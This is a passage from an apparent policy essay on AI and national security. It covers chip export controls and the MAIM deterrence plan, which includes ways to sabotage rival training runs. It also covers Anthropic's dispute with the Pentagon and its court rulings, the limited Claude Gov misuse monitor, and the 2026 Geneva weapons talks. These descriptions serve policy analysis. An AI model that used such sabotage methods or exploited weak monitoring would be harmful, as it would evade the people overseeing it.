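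That is probably near the maximum effect. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows for licences, and developers can partly offset missing chips with better design. According to The Business Times, the Chinese company Z.ai says its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), matches models three or four times as large.

The United States has not consistently denied advanced chips to China either. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. By November, Nvidia was no longer shipping its H200 chip there, although the Trump administration had approved some sales.

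China and Britain also restrict what rivals can obtain. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for AI research with potential military uses, then suspended the measure a month later. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block foreign deals. They first did so in 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

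### Protecting weights and research from theft

Chip controls lose much of their value if a rival can steal a finished model's weights, because the rival then needs chips only to run the model, not to train it. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June memo directs agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that power them, from foreign adversaries.

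The November chip rule, by contrast, loosened controls on deliberate transfers by abolishing an export category for model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. A state can protect a model from theft and still let its owner send it abroad, but the change removes one legal barrier if the owner chooses the wrong customer.

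A rival can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, without breaking into anything. The Business Times reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers and partly explain why Z.ai missed its November target for releasing a larger model, GLM-5.5. To prevent distillation, a company has to monitor how customers use its model. This burdens ordinary users too, since a university that sends millions of questions for research may look much like a competitor.

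Britain and China rely partly on general laws. Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to take trade secrets for a foreign power. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export.

### Keeping enough capacity at home

A country that rents all its AI from abroad could suddenly lose access if a foreign government changed its export policy. Even the United States depends on Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The January strategy includes more computing infrastructure and more technical recruits, and it quotes an executive order that makes American "dominance" in AI national policy. Dominance is a much more ambitious goal than self-sufficiency, since it requires the United States to be ahead of every other country.

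Chinese leaders have more reason than most to fear being cut off. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", and Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. But for now, Huawei makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. The rule may therefore give the United States several years' advantage while making its chip controls less useful afterwards.

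Britain cannot realistically do everything itself. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended a twentyfold increase in public AI compute by 2030, and the government says it wants to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, runs on 5,448 Nvidia chips. Britain owns the machine and nobody abroad can simply switch it off, but US export licensing decisions could affect its replacement.

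### Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines these requirements in one plan and adds a threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a defence contractor, when the paper came out in March 2025.

The plan has three parts. Deterrence is meant to stop a great power from using AI to dominate the others. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and companies would secure their model weights and build in safeguards to block malicious use. Competitiveness covers AI weapons, careful use of AI in military command, domestic chip factories, laws for AI agents and measures to cope with rapid automation.

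Hendrycks and his co-authors call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States starts a secret project to build superintelligence. China would be at its mercy if the project succeeded, and in danger if the United States lost control of the AI. China therefore has a reason to disable the project before it finishes, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. If both governments know this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so neither should make one.

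The threat depends on sabotage being fairly easy. A state could begin with espionage, then bribe or blackmail insiders, or quietly corrupt a training run to produce a bad model. It could escalate to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. They estimate that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars. Burial would also offer only partial protection, because hackers and insiders could still get in.

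They think keeping this stand-off stable would take deliberate effort, so they want rivals to state in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

One problem is that sabotage is a much weaker punishment than nuclear retaliation, because a government that loses a training run can start another. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of escaping sabotage, five attempts would give a 67% chance that at least one escaped. A government that expected permanent supremacy might accept those odds. Rivals could also threaten other assets, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but that would risk a wider war.

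Detection is harder too. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like one that leads to a better office assistant. A rival that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but if it acts early it risks wrecking a harmless commercial project. Sabotage has to happen before the AI is ready, so states have a reason to strike early. A state with well-protected nuclear missiles, by contrast, can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack.

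Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause in AI development partly because nobody could verify it. Their own plan needs much the same information, since each state has to know what its rivals are training. They can reply that a state facing sabotage has a stronger motive to admit inspectors than one that has only promised to pause. But better protection against theft would also make a project harder for rivals to watch. Covert sabotage might well delay a race, but that doesn't justify assuming that nobody will win it.

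### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

Hendrycks and his co-writers treat superintelligence as "inescapably a matter of national security". A week later, Leicht replied in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that nothing about this was inescapable. By securitisation he means moving AI, or decisions about it, from civilian and commercial control into the national security system. He places technologies on a scale, with the Manhattan Project at one end and the internet near the other.

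His evidence was that the US government had so far spent little on military AI, and that Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, almost entirely as a civilian project. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so a government takeover would add little and might drive them away. The Chinese Communist Party treated AI companies more like carmakers than arms contractors.

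Leicht thinks people were predicting securitisation partly because it would suit them. Leading developers could use government ties to shut out newcomers, defence contractors could win business, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who dislike regulating commerce. Others then adapted their proposals to the expected change, and as money and policy followed, the prediction helped bring it about. He fears securitisation would be hard to reverse, would let officials hide decisions behind secrecy and would encourage companies to cut corners on safety.

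Much of Leicht's evidence is now out of date. The January strategy, the June memo and the November chip rule all moved AI towards the security end of his scale. But they don't show whether he was right about the cause. Governments would have done the same if AI had simply become more useful in war, and he allowed that security interests might outweigh the obstacles.

The security establishment argues that the need came first. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the department has historically used too little AI and must now integrate it quickly. BIS similarly justifies its chip rule by pointing to advances in cloud computing that let foreign companies use American computing power from abroad. This argument is reasonable for particular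 uses, since armies were using AI to find targets in Iran and Ukraine regardless of what essayists wrote. It is weaker as a defence of the general direction of policy, because an army's need for better air defence doesn't show that a chatbot company should be a strategic asset, and private firms still finance and build the leading models.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on lower safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accept that military AI is a security matter but argue that the race to adopt it makes countries less secure. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Their argument depends on the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act.

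They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. He recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people accept. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and a democratic society should decide how much to tolerate. The United States kept to this approach during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

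No comparable public decision exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety groups have filled the gap themselves, using competition with China to justify faster adoption. They also accuse these groups and companies of "safety revisionism", keeping engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while loosening what the terms require. Armed forces then install systems that have not met the usual standards. Adversaries can exploit the flaws in these systems, so a country that lowers its standards to stay ahead of China could end up weaker than China.

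This criticism does not fully apply to Hendrycks and colleagues. They want governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI close to the threshold that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. But nobody knows how to calculate that risk for an AI system, so the threshold does little to constrain anyone yet.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They are right that an army needs to know how a system fails as well as how often, but turning down a tested system that would save lives also leads to avoidable deaths.

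The official reply, in Hegseth's January memo, is that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes his slogan, "Speed wins; speed dominates", and reports that he gave the department's AI office 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics". The argument is convincing for a tool that summarises reports, because staff can easily correct its mistakes, but much less so for targeting or for software that protects a power grid. If the army has to offer a new model every month, a test that takes three months will always be two or three models behind. Measuring speed of deployment without publishing failure rates also gives managers a reason to skip the test.

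### What a state could do without military AI

A state could meet three of the four requirements without its armed forces using advanced AI. Customs officers and licensing officials can deny chips to rivals. Companies, police and civilian security services can guard model weights. Civilian firms can build data centres and train models, as they mostly do already. These policies may still serve military ends.

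Civilians could do some of the defence work for which states say they need AI. Civilian agencies and software companies can use it to find and repair flaws in the computer systems of hospitals, banks and power grids, and they could repair the army's networks too. Whether intelligence work counts as military can depend on who runs the agency. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is civilian and answers to the foreign secretary, while its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, belongs to the Department of War. Using the same model to analyse the same intercept could therefore count as civilian use in Britain and military use in the United States.

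AI in military command and weapons cannot be separated in this way. A general who uses a model to plan a battle is using military AI, whoever built the model, and so is a crew whose drone navigates through jamming by itself. A state could give up these uses and still defend itself, but it would have to accept slower decisions or buy more shells and aircraft and recruit more soldiers. The kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues propose would still be possible, since the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without advanced AI, but sabotaging networks that AI defends would be harder.

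A middle power could also leave military AI to an ally. Britain might keep AI out of its own command posts and rely on American forces that use it widely. That would demilitarise British AI without removing AI from Britain's defence, but Britain would depend on a foreign government for military AI.

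## Limits that AI companies set on military use

A state that buys military AI from private suppliers depends on their terms as well as their technology, even when they are domestic companies. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. The lawsuits that followed produced unusually detailed evidence of how a supplier can limit a military customer, and of how much of that control the supplier loses once a model runs on a classified network.

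### How a supplier can restrict a military customer

An AI company can limit military use of its models through a usage policy, a contract clause, refusals trained into them, control of hosting, and the right to withdraw.

A usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do. It deters customers who keep their word and gives the company grounds to close the accounts of those who don't, but the company can act only on violations it knows about. On Anthropic's commercial service, software can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a much weaker monitor. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic would probably learn of a violation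 only if somebody reported it.

A company can tailor a contract clause to a particular customer's work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners were looser than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. If an army breaks a clause, the company can sue or end the contract, but on a classified network the evidence it needs is secret. An officer facing an incoming missile also has no time to ask the company for an exception. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, recalls Anthropic's leaders telling him in December 2025 that his department would have to call the company in real time to get one.

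Trained refusals are part of the model weights, so they apply wherever the model runs, and nobody at the company has to see the prompt. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that training remains in effect on a classified network. But a model has only the information that its users and their software give it. If an officer asks it to rank vehicles by threat, it cannot determine whether a person will review the list or a drone will act on it. A user can also divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so they can reject one that refuses too much.

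Suppliers may also relax refusals for official customers. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

A supplier has the most control when it runs the model on its own computers, because it can then read prompts, filter answers and suspend an account in the middle of a task. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the department or its main contractor. It cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only offer a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

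A company's remaining option is to withdraw by refusing to renew a contract or supply new models, but a copy already on a classified network would still run. The army would lose upgrades first, which matters because AI is changing quickly. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), one of the judges in the case said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

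Governments can also restrict companies from withdrawing their models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the ban on unapproved changes in President Trump's June memo also covers disabling or degrading a model that troops depend on. The Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private production for national defence, is a stronger threat. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions.

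### From company bans to lawful use

Google set the best-known early ban in 2018. After the Project Maven protests, it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited all "military and warfare" uses.

OpenAI then removed that phrase but kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. The change allowed it to work with armed forces on tasks such as cyber defence. By the end of 2024 it had agreed to work with the arms manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones. Google dropped its list of banned uses in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, much as Altman had the year before.

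Since that change, Google has promised in its principles to maintain human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but the principles do not rule out weapons. OpenAI's general policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids customers to use its models to develop or use weapons and requires OpenAI's approval for national security work. Its agreement with the Pentagon has separate terms. Anthropic permits much military work but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

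These published policies matter less than they used to for the American armed forces. Hegseth's January 2026 memo ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. This standard, usually called "all lawful purposes", lets the military use a model for anything the law allows. A company that forbids the general public to use its model for weapons work may still have to permit it in a Pentagon contract. In Europe, as Constantin points out, a laboratory that refused a military use would also have to rely on its contract, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence.

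### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance already applied in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The trouble began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two:

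- It would not allow lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough when a mistake could kill people.
- It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban on two named functions, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical, so a better model might eventually have removed it. It objected to surveillance on grounds that were about the law, and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

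Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. Amodei also published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI weapons and surveillance, and the press reported on the dispute. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act if it refused. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

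Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch suppliers.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here".

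### Why a California judge ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had made his two designations under different laws, and Congress assigned challenges under each law to a different court. A district court in California heard the challenge to one designation, along with the challenges to Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to the other.

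In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In his assessment, Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to treat it as a greater risk. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a supply chain risk. Lin also thought that announcing the punishment on social media, before officials had made the necessary findings, made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company.

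The Northern District of California ruling was just as critical of the security case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no means of doing so. The government did not rebut this evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future model. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its lack of trust in the company. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and therefore not an open argument over contract terms.

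She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, although the law requires it. The regulations required an assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. And Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. On that point she relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

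Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But she objected to punishing the company, since the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI during an active war. On 25 September, they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

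Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once, and a dispute had recently arisen over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the department could not be certain Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

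The two courts could reach different results partly because the laws differ. The 2018 act covers "any person", adversary or not, who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. On a literal reading, a company that designs a model to refuse certain orders is manipulating the model's design to deny a use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin's summary, she read the act as covering only suppliers who might sabotage a product, extract data or manipulate it in some similar way. She argued that Congress had hostile states in mind, not contractors that openly enforce their own terms. She concluded that the act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated free speech. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she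 saw no evidence of malice.

Her reading is more convincing. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and a general phrase at the end of such a list normally refers to similar conduct. The majority's reading could cover any product with a disclosed safety lock. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

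The majority has a better argument about future models. Testing can't reveal everything a model will do, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". A commander can reasonably worry about a refusal that testing missed. But OpenAI's and Google's models are black boxes too, so that worry is a reason to test every supplier's models and keep a spare model available.

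The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's timeline. In that account, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract although the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the clause. Lin put more weight on the press coverage and on what officials wrote about it.

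Timing alone can't show whether Anthropic was punished for its refusal or for its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he had threatened the designation two days earlier and tied it to the clause. But Anthropic's refusal to sign doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business. The clause probably triggered the punishment, which was probably so broad because of anger at the company.

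The majority also found no due process violation, because the department had promptly notified Anthropic and let it contest the exclusion. The 2018 act allows an agency to act first and give notice later in urgent cases. In the majority's view, the President and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

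On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

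For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that even under the designation she struck down, the government had accepted that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They could also write software for a military system with Claude if they used it under a general licence, so a ban on Claude in military systems might not have kept out code that Claude had written.

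### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It published the main clauses the next day and announced stronger wording on surveillance in early March. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but its agreement deals with them differently.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
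|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many military uses, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law |
| Where the model runs | On Pentagon or contractor systems that Anthropic cannot reach | In the cloud only, with OpenAI's own safety software and security-cleared staff |

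OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons is considerably weaker than Anthropic's. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's clause would presumably allow its model to direct a weapon that met the directive's requirements, while Anthropic's would not. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI maintains that the agreement fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, which would help against later changes if a court agreed.

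OpenAI's and Anthropic's surveillance clauses are closer to each other. OpenAI's early wording mostly restated existing law, which lets American agencies buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers. AI makes that data much easier to combine. OpenAI's March wording prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased data, but the word "intentional" could still allow an analyst to collect Americans' messages while looking for foreigners'. Anthropic's ban on "mass" surveillance also has a gap, because it does not specify how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass".

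OpenAI's technical controls could be stronger than Anthropic's. If the company really runs safety software around its model on a classified cloud, it can block a request that Anthropic would never see. Because the model runs only in the cloud, it also cannot operate on a drone that has lost its radio link, but the headquarters planning the drone's mission can still use it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, but his doubt was reasonable because outsiders cannot check how the software behaves on a classified network.

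Those controls are also in tension with current law. The D.C. Circuit majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of a supply chain risk, and OpenAI's safety software is also meant to block some government requests. A future secretary could use the same reasoning against OpenAI in a dispute. If the software blocked an order during an operation, officials might also argue that OpenAI had degraded the model without the approval that Trump's June memo requires. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

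### What a limit achieves when a rival can step in

A company's refusal keeps AI out of a military use only if no other supplier can do the job. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. According to Constantin, the department's chief technology officer estimated that about 90% of classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September, and expected the rest to move by the end of the month. Switching took roughly seven months. Project Maven likewise continued after Google withdrew.

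A seven-month delay could still matter if a legislature used the time to pass a law. The refusal also made public what the Pentagon wanted permission to do, which a quiet contract would have hidden. And it may have helped OpenAI get better terms, since the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and needed another. That last effect is hard to prove, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI would have accepted otherwise.

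A company that sets limits on military use can lose much more than the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. A smaller company might not have survived, and executives at other companies will have noticed. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a firm may decline military business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This distinction would not justify punishing a company that offered to leave. Whether companies or elected governments should set these limits is a separate question.

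A supplier has more bargaining power when its model is clearly better than the alternatives. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was starting to use it. The government evidently found it harder to boycott a model it could not easily replace. The supplier's advantage lasts only until a competitor catches up. An army can also download an open-weight model, whose licence terms are even harder to enforce on a secret network.

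Limits would be harder to get around if all the leading suppliers adopted them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and if enough engineers at rival firms refused to build autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have fewer suppliers to choose from. But companies that compete for the same contracts have a strong reason to abandon shared limits, and an agreement among them not to sell could raise problems under competition law. Even if all American companies agreed, they could not bind suppliers in China or Russia, and the Pentagon's main argument for finding another supplier would be those countries' armed forces.

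## International limits and whether compliance can be checked

A company can restrict only its own sales, and a country's laws bind only its own companies and forces. Limits that bind rival armies therefore require an agreement between governments. So far the largest military powers have refused binding rules on AI weapons, and the governments that want such rules lack a proven way to check that others obey them.

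### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It has 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as landmines and blinding lasers. After more than ten years of discussing autonomous weapons, the members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a new protocol.

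Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign put the number of supporting states at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, described the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

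The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent. The CCW works by consensus, so any of the three could block a decision.

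*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters gave ground all week. They first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

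A group of government experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028. The members will not decide whether the result should be binding until the group has a draft. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The outcome is some progress, because the group previously had only to formulate "elements" of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can still veto the text in 2028, and a document that only restated existing law would satisfy the mandate.

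Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), without the states that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only weak limits. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

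The United States says it prefers voluntary norms, and some already exist. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, whose supporters include Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not China or Russia. The United States and China both signed a general call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague the same year. China declined to sign a more detailed text at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these texts provides for inspections, so a government can sign one without changing what it does.

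### Why inspection makes agreements harder

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. If two rivals both build more weapons, the balance of power between them may barely change, and both would save money by agreeing not to. Such agreements are uncommon, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

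Their explanation is that inspectors learn too much. Someone who searches a base for banned missiles also sees its defences, its stocks of permitted weapons and the best places to bomb. A workable deal needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains more by using what it learns than by keeping the agreement. For some weapons, no amount of inspection meets both conditions.

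Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet he kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

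Between the world wars, the great powers had more success limiting battleships than military aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and inspections were unnecessary. The powers failed to limit military aircraft because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain also opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in store.

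Inspection may not always have been the main obstacle. Germany and Japan, for example, abandoned arms limits in the 1930s because they wanted to expand. But the theory explains why rivals who agree on little else have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Most AI is hard to inspect, as aircraft were, although a very large data centre is almost as hard to hide as a battleship.

### A worked example

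Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to restrain their military AI. The table gives invented values for what each outcome is worth to them, with state A's payoff first.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without inspection, states A and B will both arm. If B doesn't arm, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by not arming. B faces the same choice, so each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if neither had armed.

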